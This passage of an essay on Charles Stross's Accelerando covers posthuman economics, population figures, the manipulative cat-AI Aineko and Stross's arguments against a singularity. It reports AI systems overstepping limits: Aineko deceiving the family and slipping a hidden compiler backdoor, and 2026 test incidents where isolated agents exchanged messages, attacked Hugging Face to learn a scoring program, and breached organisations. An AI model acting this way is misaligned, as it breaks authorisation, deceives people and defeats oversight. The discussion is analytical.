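| One day on 100 watts | Proofs | Songs | Proofs given up for each song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine mind | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

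Suppose a machine is ten thousand times as productive as a human at writing songs and a million times as productive at writing proofs. It gives up 100 proofs for each song it writes, while the human gives up only one. If the human sells the machine a song for 50 proofs, the machine saves 50 proofs compared with writing the song itself, and the human gets 50 proofs instead of the one they could have written in that time. Human labour therefore keeps a positive price, as Ricardo's argument predicts.

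The human still has to pay for 100 watts. A machine could use a day's supply of that power to produce a million proofs, so the seller can charge nearly a million proofs for it, and the human has earned 50 proofs. The price of a song cannot rise above 100 proofs, because the machines would then write their own. Even at that price, a day's work buys a ten-thousandth of a day's energy, which keeps the human alive for less than nine seconds.

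The largest share of living costs that human wages can cover is a human's output divided by what a machine could produce with the same energy, in the job where humans do best relative to machines. In the example, that job is songs, and the share is 1/10,000. Comparative advantage ensures that humans have a best job, but not that it pays enough to live on.

Something similar happened to working horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that Britain had more than three million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He writes that there was always some wage at which they could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

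The example depends on energy being so scarce that people and machines must bid for the same supply. Energy is far from that scarce today. A hundred watts for a day is 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs 36 US cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and most people earn far more than that. Food costs more than electricity, because crops store only about 1% of the sunlight they receive, but most people can still afford it. The novel's economy comes closer to the example as its machines approach using all of the Sun's output.

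It also assumes that a machine can do every human job. Someone might pay extra for a song because a human wrote it, and no machine could then compete. Sirhan, a historian, values the returning crew for this sort of reason, and regards the memories on their ship as a windfall. But the example leaves out the time it takes to deal with a human. The machine gains 50 proofs from buying a song and could produce them itself in about four seconds, so the deal would be a loss if negotiating took longer, unless the machine left the talking to a much smaller program.

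Owning resources would help humans more than any improvement in their skills. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, about seven and a half square metres of sunlight would grow enough food for one person, if crops stored 1% of the energy. Anyone with a secure right to that much sunlight could live without working, and anyone with more could rent out the rest at posthuman prices. A tax would also work. One trillionth of the Sun's output, divided among the eleven billion people in "Curator", would give each person about 35 kilowatts.

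The economist Robin Hanson has reached similar conclusions about uploads, though not in response to Stross. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that cheap copying would push an upload's wages down towards the cost of running it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects ordinary humans to lose their jobs too, though those who own shares or property could live well because the economy would grow fast. People who own nothing would depend on charity or the state.

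Humans in the novel are therefore too poor to stay in the inner solar system both because of how they think and because of who owns it. A tax of a trillionth would hardly slow the Vile Offspring down, but someone would have to enforce it, and in "Curator" the bailiffs work for the Offspring.

### Capital without people

Several critics think Economics 2.0 depicts finance as it already exists. In *The Singularity Is Here* (2009), the cultural theorist Steven Shaviro reads the novel's singularity as an image of finance capital, and his title suggests he thinks little of this belongs to the future. Joshua Raulerson's *Singularities* (2013), a book about the singularity in fiction and technology, also takes the economics of such stories seriously. *Accelerando I*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, treats the novel as criticism of financial and legal engineering from before the 2008 crash.

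In the stronger versions of this reading, the singularity perfects capitalism rather than ending it, and financial derivatives become the superhuman agents that exploit what is left of humanity. The novel's conscious, predatory companies and the bailiffs who outlast the currency both support this.

But the bulletin in "Curator" says that capitalism has collapsed, and it describes the replacement in terms that would suit Manfred's planning network. In "Troubadour" Gianni objects that this kind of planning is "not human". So the novel could equally be about a planned economy that is no longer planned for people. "Exploitation" doesn't quite fit either, at least in Marx's sense of owners living off the surplus that workers produce, because the Vile Offspring want the matter that humans are living on and have no need for human workers.

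In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, an article about the novel, Marszalski notes that mercantilists, Marxists and neoliberals all begin with scarcity and assume that an economy exists to satisfy the needs of biological human beings. Economics 2.0 still has scarcity, because its minds compete for matter and energy, but it no longer has human customers and may work very well by its own standards without them.

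Stross later compared real corporations to alien invaders in *Invaders from Mars*, a 2010 blog post. He called them hive organisms that people join and leave, with no empathy and little interest in the distant future. In a 2017 talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he described them as slow artificial intelligences that have pursued their own goals for centuries. Both descriptions would fit Manfred's thoughts at the airport in "Troubadour", though real companies still need people to do the work.

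Stross also criticized libertarian economics in *Why I want Bitcoin to die in a fire* (2013). He compared libertarianism to Leninism, saying both were consistent theories with some good points that would work only if real people were replaced with simpler ones. In "Troubadour", Gianni similarly complains that the free-market economists of the Chicago School and his own Marxist predecessors both wrongly assumed that people are rational.

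## What happens to ordinary humans, and do any survive?

In *Accelerando*, machines take over most of the thinking long before humans become a minority of the people. According to a bulletin in "Halo", which is set in the 2030s, nearly nine billion human brains supply 10^28 MIPS out of a total of 10^33, or one part in a hundred thousand. The same bulletin gives the machines only ten thousand times the power of the brains, so one of Stross's figures is off by a factor of ten, but the human share is tiny either way.

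At first this does them little harm. In the opening bulletin of "Router", a decade later, people in rich countries regard genius, good looks and a long life as basic human rights. The trouble starts when the new minds want Earth's raw materials. The narrator of "Nightfall" remarks that people with biological bodies make poor use of the planet's silicon and rare elements, and that there will probably be a war.

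### Nine billion, ten, eleven, six

The narrator gives a population figure in most of the later bulletins.

| Chapter | Decade | Humans, according to the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| "Halo" | 2030s | Nearly nine billion, with growth about to turn negative |
| "Router", at the moment of maximum change | 2040s | About ten billion, of whom eight in ten have joined the new order |
| "Router", last bulletin | 2040s or soon after | About two billion mostly unmodified people left on Earth |
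| "Nightfall" | 2050s | "Billions" refuse the new order; "hundreds of millions" have uploaded |
| "Curator" | 2070s | About eleven billion "in various states of life and undeath" |
| "Elector" | 2080s | Six billion, or sixty billion with copies and simulations of the dead |
| "Survivor" | Centuries later | No total; people live scattered across a hundred light years |

The human population keeps rising after "Halo", although it was supposed to start shrinking. Cheap anti-ageing treatments could explain this, since almost half of the ten billion people in "Router" were born before the millennium.

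The figures for how many people join the new order are harder to reconcile. At the moment of maximum change, eight in ten have joined, leaving out two billion of the ten billion people, which matches the last bulletin in "Router". But in "Nightfall", set some years later, only hundreds of millions have given up their bodies, and people who still have them are not yet a minority.

A generous reader can reconcile part of this. The people who have joined in "Router" live among clouds of software agents, which someone could have while keeping a body. On that reading, eight billion people are augmented in the 2040s, and a few hundred million of them go further and upload in the 2050s. But this doesn't fit the last bulletin in "Router", where the new society has no bodies left in it. Reordering the bulletins doesn't help either, because Venus is still due to be demolished at the moment of maximum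 change and is already a cloud of debris in "Nightfall". *Asimov's* printed the two stories seven months apart, and Stross may have changed his mind about the pace in between.

The narrator's count of humanity falls from eleven billion in "Curator" to six billion in "Elector". The method of counting may only have changed, since the first figure seems to include some uploads and ghosts, while the second excludes copies and the simulated dead. Otherwise, nearly half of humanity dies between the two chapters without anyone mentioning it.

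### From walled towns to balloon cities

People refuse the new order for different reasons. Some of their leaders call uploads and AIs soulless machines. Many others are just frightened of robots that copy a brain by peeling it away layer by layer, and sales of electrified tinfoil hats reach a record. By the end of "Router", those who have refused live behind filters that block most information, and they cannot understand why the civilisation they resented has gone quiet.

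In "Elector", most people with bodies still live on Earth, but the plants there are starving for lack of sunlight. The narrator says anyone "with half a clue" is trying to leave. The refugees' cities float in Saturn's upper atmosphere under continent-sized balloons of hot hydrogen. A few million people live there, fewer than one in a thousand of the six billion people. They have copied Brussels building by building and put it next to the Boston Museum of Science, through a planning error or as a joke. The rest of Earth's surface is due to follow, after which the Vile Offspring will core the planet "like an apple".

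By the chapter "Curator", Pamela is old and arthritic because she has refused gene therapy, partly to make Amber feel guilty. She steals a Mercury space capsule from Sirhan's museum and carries the Slug out to the bailiffs. She dies in the explosion that follows, leaving no upload or backup.

The narrator describes the latest generation of the Vile Offspring as less openly hostile to humans than those of the 2050s and 2070s, but much more alien. That earlier hostility happens mostly offstage. A later bulletin in "Elector" addresses the reader as "little tapeworm" and compares a tapeworm's thousand neurons with a human's hundred billion. The gap between human thought and the thinking that goes on around the Sun is about as large, and the narrator describes the places where people still live as wildlife preserves. This suggests the Offspring mostly ignore people and would take their planet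 without thinking of it as an attack.

### The newly made dead

The Offspring take a closer interest in the dead, and they "resimulate" historical figures by reconstructing them in software from records rather than from their brains. They infer a person's genome from the descendants of relatives, then work backwards to a mind that fits both the genome and the person's writings. They run this mind through its life and then transmit it to Saturn, where charities provide a body.

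The newcomers get an orientation notice, which Stross prints in full. It is partly a parody of a help page, with separate instructions for Europeans who remember living before 1580 and may think the Earth is flat. It is also the novel's most detailed account of how ordinary people live after the singularity.

The city provides necessities for free, including food, water, air, power, housing, plain clothes and monster trucks. Gianni proposed something similar in "Troubadour" when he suggested taking things out of the economy altogether. The city will grow a house for anyone who asks, but it will not hand out weapons, self-copying machines or anything still in copyright. A new body after an incurable illness costs money, though murder victims get theirs at the killer's expense.

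Newcomers will have trouble paying for anything beyond this, because a century of change has made nearly all their skills useless. Guilds and cooperatives offer training and loans. The city is richer than any society the newcomers remember, but it is a backwater compared with its neighbours, who use Economics 2.0. Residents may sign contracts with those neighbours, but doing so is listed in the notice as stupid, along with buying bridges and murder. Forming a limited liability company is listed as illegal, with a cross-reference to "singularity".

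According to the notice, resimulated people have never been alive before. They may remember dying, but that memory is fabricated, like all their others. They have "no intrinsic moral right" to the identity they believe is theirs. If the original person is definitely dead, they may use the name, but they have no claim on the original's property, contracts or descendants. In "Tourist", Manfred wanted a legal definition of a person that would cover the revived dead. Saturn's law does recognise resimulated people, but as new people with someone else's memories.

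They become citizens by asking, and registration usually takes less than four hours. Until then, anyone can challenge their status as sapient beings. Asking is one of the tests of sapience, so a person too confused to ask could presumably fail. Some of the Oxford philosophers in the chapter might be at risk, because they have become almost catatonic on learning what they are.

Nobody on Saturn knows why the Offspring do this. The notice lists the study of history, role-playing games, revenge and economic forgery as possible reasons. In his 2025 comments on LessWrong, Stross compared the resimulated to AI slop and called their arrival a denial-of-service attack on humanity, a kind of attack that floods a system with requests until it stops working.

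### Amber's election

Democracy is the system most exposed to such a flood. In "Elector", Amber runs for Saturn's assembly and calls for a state of emergency and a total effort to build a starship. She expects the Vile Offspring to come for Saturn too within a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The conservationistas, who oppose her accelerationista party, want to stay, and the Sadeq who came home on her ship is becoming one of their leading thinkers.

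Hardly anyone remembers that Amber was once a queen. She plans to visit the whole electorate at once by sending out partial copies of herself, dressed in enough different ways that only a few thousand voters see each outfit. Annette, her election agent, tells her that people who have lived through decades of media warfare will ignore her clothes and listen to what she says. The resimulated are easier to influence but more timid, and Annette wants a conservative image to go with a radical programme.

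She loses the election. *Elector*, Writing Atlas' short summary of the story, attributes this mainly to newly uploaded people who oppose her platform. If so, the Vile Offspring decided the result, whether or not they meant to. Saturn grants citizenship to anyone who asks, and the Offspring can create as many people as they like. By the narrator's count, there are 54 billion copies and simulated dead, so releasing about one in ten thousand of them would match the few million people already on Saturn. The Franklin Collective's objection to one person, one vote in "Tourist" was self-interested, but the election shows that it had some merit.

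The voters' caution may have been reasonable. At the start of the chapter, the narrator says that Saturn's festivities will last almost twenty Saturn years, or nearly 600 Earth years, before the "Demolition". That is more than eighteen times Amber's estimate. But by "Survivor", which Sirhan places about 190 years after the family's departure, clouds of tiny computers have replaced the planets. Amber was right about the danger, though the novel does not make clear whether her estimate of the date was correct.

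Manfred has another plan. The lobsters he helped in the 2010s now have large starships, and they offer to carry uploaded humans out of the solar system if the humans will explore and make maps for them. The arrangement is much like the one Manfred once made for the lobsters with Bob Franklin. People who want to leave no longer have to persuade everybody else to help them.

### Who controls the cat?

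By the time of the election, Aineko is running the city. Newcomers learn from the notice that the executive is a "weakly godlike intelligence" known as Hello Kitty, Beautiful Cat or Aineko, and that human-designed software did the job less well.

Pamela thought until the end of her life that she controlled the cat. She tells Amber in "Curator" that she used the Thompson hack, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler turns source code into working software, and a doctored compiler can add a hidden trapdoor to the programs it produces, including new versions of itself, so that someone who reads the source code finds nothing wrong. Amber therefore missed Pamela's trapdoor when she checked the cat's code.

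Aineko, then using an orang-utan's body, explains that it regularly rebuilds its software with a compiler it made itself, starting from the controller of an alarm clock. This is a sensible defence, since a compiler with no connection to the doctored one cannot inherit its trapdoor. So Annette could still override the cat in "Tourist", but by the 2070s Pamela had lost control of it without noticing.

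### What Aineko wants from Manfred

In *Survivor*, Stross (2005) returns to the family in New Japan, a diamond cylinder fifty kilometres long near the brown dwarf that Amber's ship once visited. Life there is comfortable. Machines in every room can rebuild a body in a minute, so the children play war games with real wounds. Sirhan and Rita spent about a century dead, waiting for somewhere suitable to raise a family. Their son Manni, the clone of Manfred, is seven and has three arms. Amber has set off for the edge of the observable universe and is due back in about 300 billion years.

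Sirhan also visits a recording of Manfred in a temple. The recording forgets each conversation as soon as it ends. When Sirhan mentions on one visit that the cat has turned up at his house, the recording is curious enough to have itself put back into a body.

Aineko has received a message from the far end of the router network, supposedly from another copy of Manfred, who travelled there with Amber and a copy of Aineko. The message offers a short cut to the great minds at the edge of the universe and an explanation of who built the wormholes, but it might be an attack. Aineko wants Manfred to meet the message and judge whether it is genuine. Aineko won't use its own internal model of him, because a hostile message could learn too much about Aineko from it. It needs a Manfred who has all his memories but has never been part of its mind.

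Aineko plans to run a copy of Manfred with the message in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from everything else, and then destroy the sandbox and the copy. Only one bit of information will come out, a yes or a no.

Manfred asks whether the copy can be spared. Aineko refuses because a copy that knew it would live by vouching for the message would have a reason to lie. And if Aineko planned to rescue the copy, a hostile message could hide an attack inside it. Nobody else in the novel contains a dangerous mind this carefully, including the humans who dealt with Aineko.

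In return Aineko offers Pamela, whom it has rebuilt from memory, and promises to leave the family alone for good. The cat claims that it drove the couple apart because "a contented Manfred is an idle Manfred", and that by the time he burned out, Amber was ready to take his place. It calls raising Macxs a good hobby and says they make interesting pets. Aineko could have caused the split, since some of the software that soured Manfred's dreams of Pamela in "Troubadour" ran on the cat, but Pamela warns Manfred that Aineko lies.

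She urges him to refuse just as he agrees. Aineko laughs and says he has given it permission to copy and enslave him. Manni, who has been listening at the door, kills the cat with the bone scythe on his third arm.

Manfred thinks Aineko planned this too. He says it wanted to be rid of the family and gave them good reasons to hate it so they would feel the matter was closed. He supposes his copy is already dead, and neither he nor Pamela learns whether the answer was yes or no. They decide to try again, and the book ends as they go to see how their descendants are coping with freedom.

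### Arnold and Stross disagree

At face value, this is a fairly happy ending. Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, put together *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* in 2025. He wanted a detailed picture of a future in which AI spreads without anyone taking control, defensive technology keeps rivals in balance, and something like a normal economy survives. He thought the novel was about as optimistic as a coherent account of such a future could be.

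In a postscript, though, Arnold doubted that humans would survive as well as they do in the book, mainly because a single expansionist civilisation could overrun them. He also argued, in a point he associates with Robin Hanson, that people can live well above subsistence only while there are new resources to claim. Once all the matter is taken, the population grows until everyone has just enough to stay alive, unless something limits reproduction. New Japan is comfortable because humans are still spreading to new brown dwarfs, so this argument would apply later, when there are none left.

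Stross answered in the comments that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than Arnold believed. He said that the narrator, Aineko, is a superhuman AI that isn't benevolent and looks like a pet because people are easier to manipulate that way. He wrote that the people in the last chapter "aren't even themselves" but simulations that Aineko is running for its own reasons. Arnold replied that he had missed or forgotten this and would keep it in mind as he reread the book.

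In a 2013 blog post, "Crib Sheet: Accelerando", Stross wrote that most of humanity is wiped out and then brought back in mutilated form by the Vile Offspring. He called the cat's body "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster". In May 2026 he wrote on Hacker News, as cstross, that the entire species is extinct by the end of the novel and survives only as simulations or memories "recalled by something arguably not alive".

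### Does the novel bear him out?

The novel supports Stross's view of Aineko's character. The cat says it has manipulated three generations of the family, and it waits until Manfred is about to agree before admitting that the test will kill a copy of him.

It also fits his claim about the narrator, though the novel never states it outright. The narrator of "Survivor" says "I", describes the human settlement as an "infestation" and calls people "canned apes". Aineko talks about naked apes in the same chapter. The narrator does refer to Aineko in the third person, and asks if anyone in the family ever wondered what the cat wanted, which would sound like a grievance coming from Aineko. If Aineko is the narrator, the last scene is also more sinister, because Pamela looks forward to life "without adult supervision" while the cat that promised to leave them alone is still there, reporting what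 they say and feel.

It is plausible but not certain that most humans die. In "Elector", most people with bodies are still on Earth, although Stross told Arnold that only refugees in the far corners of the solar system are left by then. By "Survivor", Earth no longer exists. Billions may have died with it, or they might have moved to Saturn, joined the Vile Offspring or left as uploads with the lobsters. Uploads would need little room on the lobsters' ships, as on Amber's.

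His claim that the survivors are simulations has some support too. Pamela died without a backup, so the woman in "Survivor" can only be a reconstruction. She tells Manni that posthumans can simulate people accurately, "inner states and all". When Manfred asks whether the family's memories are their own, Aineko says they are, but that remembering an event doesn't mean it happened. The narrator describes a public square in New Japan as "meatspace, or a reasonable simulation thereof".

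A suspicious reader could also point to New Japan's distance from the remains of Earth. It is a hundred trillion kilometres, or more than ten light years, but the brown dwarf New Japan orbits was less than three light years away in "Router". That might be a flaw in the simulation, but it is more likely Stross's mistake, as he makes similar ones elsewhere.

The plot counts against him. Aineko comes to New Japan because it needs a Manfred who has never been part of its mind. If it were already simulating everyone there, the Manfred it asked for would be part of its mind too, and so would not meet that requirement. Aineko would also have no trouble getting a recording out of the temple, which it says it cannot break into.

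Stross could reply that Aineko is replaying the events later from memory. His Hacker News comment is consistent with this, since it mentions memories as well as simulations. But in that case there were real people in New Japan when the events took place, and the replay is not evidence that they later died out.

In a weaker sense, the survivors are also not themselves. Sirhan and Rita have both been dead and rebuilt, and Manfred has at least two sets of memories in a new body. Someone who thinks a copy is never the original might say that everyone the reader knew is gone, even if New Japan is physically real. The orientation notice in "Elector" instead distinguishes people who have been resurrected from those who have only been resimulated. By that standard, Manfred, Sirhan and Rita have survived and Pamela has not.

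Critics disagree about how much an author's later explanation should count. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is not the standard for judging a work. Few readers are so strict, and Stross is the best witness to what he had in mind. He has been consistent about Aineko since at least 2013. His memory for details is less reliable, as with the date of "Lobsters". He told Arnold he began the stories in 1998, but the novel's last line gives June 1999.

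Arnold can't be blamed for missing the simulation. Readers can work out from the novel alone that Aineko is dangerous, that it may be telling the story, and that it made the Pamela of the last chapter. But they have to rely on Stross himself to learn that it also made everybody else.

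## Why does Stross think a singularity will not happen?

Stross was more hopeful about future technology when *Accelerando* came out than he has been since. In a 2005 interview that Glenn quotes, he assumed that mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would exist by the late 21st century, and he saw no real practical obstacle to connecting human brains directly to computers. He expected these two developments to matter more than everything that had happened to humanity since the start of farming.

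Neither forecast needs a machine more intelligent than a person. The nanotechnology still has decades to arrive. Brain-computer links had already begun in a small way. *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia* (Hochberg et al., 2006) described a paralysed man who moved a cursor using electrodes implanted in his brain. Such implants pick up signals about movement. Stross also had in mind a link to the software running on the brain, by which he presumably meant the mind, and nobody has come close to that.

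He was less definite about the singularity itself. In *From Dungeons to Singularity*, another interview from 2005, he said the book took its family through a "hard take-off singularity" in the middle of the century, although its first part is titled "Slow Takeoff". He discussed this mainly as a problem for novelists, who have to find a plot in a world where human thoughts affect events about as much as barking dogs affect air traffic control. He thought he would almost certainly never write another novel about it. He had also put a sarcastic wiki on his website about writers who use the singularity as "Magic Pixie Dust".

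Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) reports a quarrel between Stross and Michael Anissimov, a blogger who campaigned for a safe singularity. Anissimov considered a singularity very likely for any species that survives long enough to enhance its own intelligence. He wrote that even if nothing could be much cleverer than a human, the ability to copy minds as software would multiply humanity's capacity for thought at least a hundredfold.

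Stross answered in the comments that an engineer can't design a machine around a part that nobody has designed yet. He called himself agnostic about whether a singularity would do humanity any good. He would like to live for ever and change bodies at will, but he was not going to plan his life around this becoming possible on 27 January 2031 or any other date. Anissimov replied that many advocates also thought a singularity might never happen, but regarded it as a cause worth working for. By this point the two men disagreed more about whether to work towards a singularity than about whether one was possible.

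### Who would want a machine with a will?

Stross went further in a blog post on 22 June 2011, copied in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*. His view, in short, was that "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He wrote the post to correct readers of *Accelerando* who kept emailing him on the assumption that he expected a singularity soon.

The long version is more cautious. Stross says he cannot prove that a human-equivalent AI won't rapidly improve itself into something like a god, that uploading won't work, or that we are not living in a simulation, but he thinks the prospects are poor.

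Stross's argument about AI starts from Vinge's assumption that superhuman machines will come by way of human-equivalent ones. He thinks human-equivalent machines are unlikely because human intelligence grew out of the human body, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. A company that has spent years developing a machine wants useful work from it and has no reason to add laziness, bad moods, a need for sleep or goals of the machine's own. Stross does not want his self-driving car to argue about where they are going, or his robot housekeeper to watch sport all day.

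Stross also expects legal obstacles. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder. Genetic algorithms might amount to genocide, because they discard the programs that fail. Societies already restrict destructive research on human embryos, and he thinks they might restrict research on borderline conscious software for similar reasons.

In the comments he added a technical difficulty. The brain may be so specialised for running what he calls "a shaved plains ape" that engineers who copied it could not easily improve the copy. This is the closest he comes to saying that self-improving AI can't be built, and it applies only to AI modelled on a brain. The rest of his argument is about what people will want and allow.

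Anissimov objected to both parts. The New Atlantis, a journal hostile to his movement, quotes his reply: "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." He said that if one country banned the work, the people who supported it would go to another. A reader called Simon made much the same point under the essay. He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could.

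This is a serious problem for any forecast about what nobody will want, since one capable group that wants it is enough to prove the forecast wrong. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam later made a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a guest post on Stross's blog. He wrote that very little work on strong AI was going on because the incentives were weak. A few enthusiasts would not refute that claim, because it concerns the amount of effort.

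Events since then have refuted it. Several of the world's most valuable companies now compete to build more general and more independent systems. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Stross seems to have assumed that buyers would want machines for chores such as driving and housework, where independence is a nuisance. But a machine that can do AI research unsupervised is worth a great deal to an AI company.

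His expectation about the law has not come true so far. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not address whether software can suffer. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Stross could fairly say that his prediction depends on people coming to believe that some machine is conscious, and there is no general agreement on that yet.

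### Does AI have to be like us?

Another reply concerns the step from human-like to human-level intelligence. According to a summary by IEET, a think tank interested in human enhancement, of the 2011 debate, Anissimov and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that general intelligence need not work as human intelligence does, or arise in the same way. Anissimov pointed out that engineers had built aircraft without copying birds and submarines without copying fish.

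The language models of the 2020s support them, since nobody had to copy a brain to make one. Stross was right that developers would leave out sleep and boredom, but the models have still become very capable.

Alex Knapp, who wrote about technology for *Forbes*, agreed with Stross. His *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (Knapp, 2011) opened a three-part series on the essay with the argument about AI. According to IEET's summary, he thought computers were excellent at particular kinds of thinking and at helping humans think, but that even a very able AI would lack the independence and breadth to set off runaway self-improvement. During the debate he added that scientists barely understood intelligence or consciousness, and that this might hold AI back for centuries.

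One of his examples was that computers were good at chess tactics but no match for humans at long-term strategy. This was doubtful even in 2011, when the best programs already beat the best players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from the rules alone, and grandmasters have since looked for ideas in its long-term sacrifices.

Stross also looked to the body for signs of human-level AI. When an interviewer asked him by email in 2011 what would make him expect it within five years, he suggested a good simulation of a neuron together with a working outline of the whole nervous system. Alternatively, he said, if someone showed him a household robot that could clean a toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans, he would start stocking up on tinned food and ammunition.

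Neither test has much to do with the abilities that have improved fastest since. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and the best AI score on its top tier was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Such a system may still be unable to clean a toilet. Stross seems right that housework would be a late and difficult step. But he also treated it as a sign of general intelligence, and AI mathematical ability turned out not to depend on being able to do housework.

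A commenter under his essay, possibly Stross himself, compared a newly switched-on AI to a baby that spends months babbling and trying to eat its foot. The commenter suspected that a conversational AI would be of little use unless it first spent a long time learning about the world around it. Language models do spend a long time learning, but they learn almost entirely from records that people have left, and many people find them useful.

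Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about the wages of uploads, thought Stross had missed the main questions. In *Stross on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he called Stross's post "a bit of a rant" and said most thoughtful believers would agree that designers would leave out human failings where they could. That point does not settle when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether the gains will stay in one place, or how much faster the world economy will grow.

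Hanson also argued against a sudden takeoff, in a post from the same day that Stross had linked to. According to IEET's summary, he thought "intelligence" was a vague word for being good at many different things, much like "betterness". Nobody expects an inventor to discover betterness in general and use it to become better at everything, so it would be odd to expect a machine to do this with intelligence. This is a better argument against a sudden takeoff than any in Stross's essay, because it would apply even if everyone wanted a takeoff.

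### The serving hand

Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes Stross's predictions from the essay. He expected no takeoff, hard or slow, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst", almost the same phrase he had used in 2005 to describe what happens in *Accelerando*. Instead, he foresaw "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense what people need and respond to it. They would have the intelligence of a serving hand, and humans would be at risk only if they harboured self-destructive impulses.

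He borrowed a design for such machines from the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder. Some people with brain damage attach their sense of self to an object outside their bodies. If consciousness can be redirected in this way, engineers might build an AI whose sense of self is its owner. It would feel the owner's needs as its own and have no competing needs. It might still hurt the owner by accident, but Stross thought it extremely unlikely to make itself superintelligent.

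He used the idea in *Rule 34*, a crime novel that came out two weeks after the essay. In it, an AI that grew out of spam filtering arranges fatal accidents for spammers, so he evidently did not think machines without selves would always be safe. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he said the novel had shown non-sentient AI taking "an alarming role in human relationships", and that he had very nearly predicted a present full of language models.

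Stross's forecast of helpful machines has held up well. Today's assistants respond to ordinary language and can take a hint, which he listed among the things people would want. It is still an open question whether anything in them is conscious, but his description does not require consciousness.

His confidence about safety has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

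That month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly (*Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

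None of this proves that the machines had a will of their own. The Hugging Face agents seem to have been trying too hard at something close to their assigned task, and Anthropic's incidents began with human mistakes. But Stross had allowed for only two sources of danger, accidents and our own self-destructive impulses, and an attack that hundreds of agents cooperated on without anyone ordering it is hard to count as either.

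Readers who debated the essay online had seen the gap in its argument. More ability helps with almost any goal, so a machine may try to become more capable even if its only goal is to serve somebody, as Stephen Omohundro (2008) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives*. A hand doesn't grow a motorcycle because it doesn't make plans, but a servant who makes plans might well buy one to run errands faster.

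### A holy war over uploading

Stross predicts that uploading will meet fierce resistance and then prove less useful than people hope. He does not say that it is impossible, and he thinks only a crude dualist, someone who believes mind and body are separate substances, could find it obviously impossible.

Stross expects resistance to uploading to come from religion and to be worse than the dispute over abortion. In the comments, he argues that believers face a dilemma. If people have immortal souls, a brain scan either misses the soul and leaves a zombie in the machine, or traps the soul there, out of God's reach. A believer would regard uploading as killing or blasphemy. If the scan captures everything that matters, there was never a soul, and the believer's dead relatives are not in heaven. Stross predicts "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading becomes widespread.

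Several readers thought Stross underestimated religion's ability to adapt. One pointed out that abortion is common and religion has survived it. Another, who believed in an immortal soul, wrote that Christians had been discussing self-aware beings without souls for centuries, starting with dwarfs and other mythical creatures. Believers could decide that an upload was another such being and keep their existing beliefs. Others observed that uploading might begin in a largely secular country, where a religious ban would be unlikely.

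The novel also weakens his argument here, since the hostility to uploading in "Nightfall" does little to slow anything down. But Stross may have changed his mind about how a crowd would behave.

The argument about usefulness comes from Moravec's essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1993), which Stross quotes at length. Moravec imagined an uploaded human among programs designed for life in a network. The human would need a simulated body and surroundings, and every exchange of data would have to look like a familiar physical event. Moravec compared this to a person in a heavy diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Uploaded humans might earn a little by producing art, but they would face strong economic pressure to strip the simulation away.

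Stross adds that people might not be able to bear life without a body. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, which holds that humans have an inborn attachment to other living things. He suspects that copying the mind will be easier than reproducing the body and its interactions with the world, and that uploaded people will keep returning to reality or to good imitations of it.

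Hanson accepted that unmodified uploads would eventually lose out, but he wanted to know whether uploads would arrive before powerful hand-coded AI, and how long nearly unmodified ones would dominate if they did. In his own work, they can transform the economy long before anything replaces them. Uploads that liked trees could still do this, because an upload that spent every evening in a simulated forest could work all day at a thousand times human speed, alongside a million copies of itself.

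A reader commenting on the essay suggested that if uploading works and Moore's law continues, uploads with ordinary human motives could run much faster than real time. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) Stross doubted that Moore's law would continue. He wrote that manufacturers were already working at a scale of 20 nanometres and could not go much smaller. They could stack circuits in layers, but the layers would overheat, and each would add at least as much to the cost as the one before.

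Companies have since got round some of this by spending more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* in Tom's Hardware (2026). Much of that money is for data-centre chips. The shortage of computing that Stross expected has therefore not held AI back in the way his answer suggests, though someone still has to fund the computing.

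The rest of his case about uploading remains untested. Nobody has copied a mammal's brain, let alone a person's, so a holy war over uploading could not have happened yet.

### Why bring in the simulation argument?

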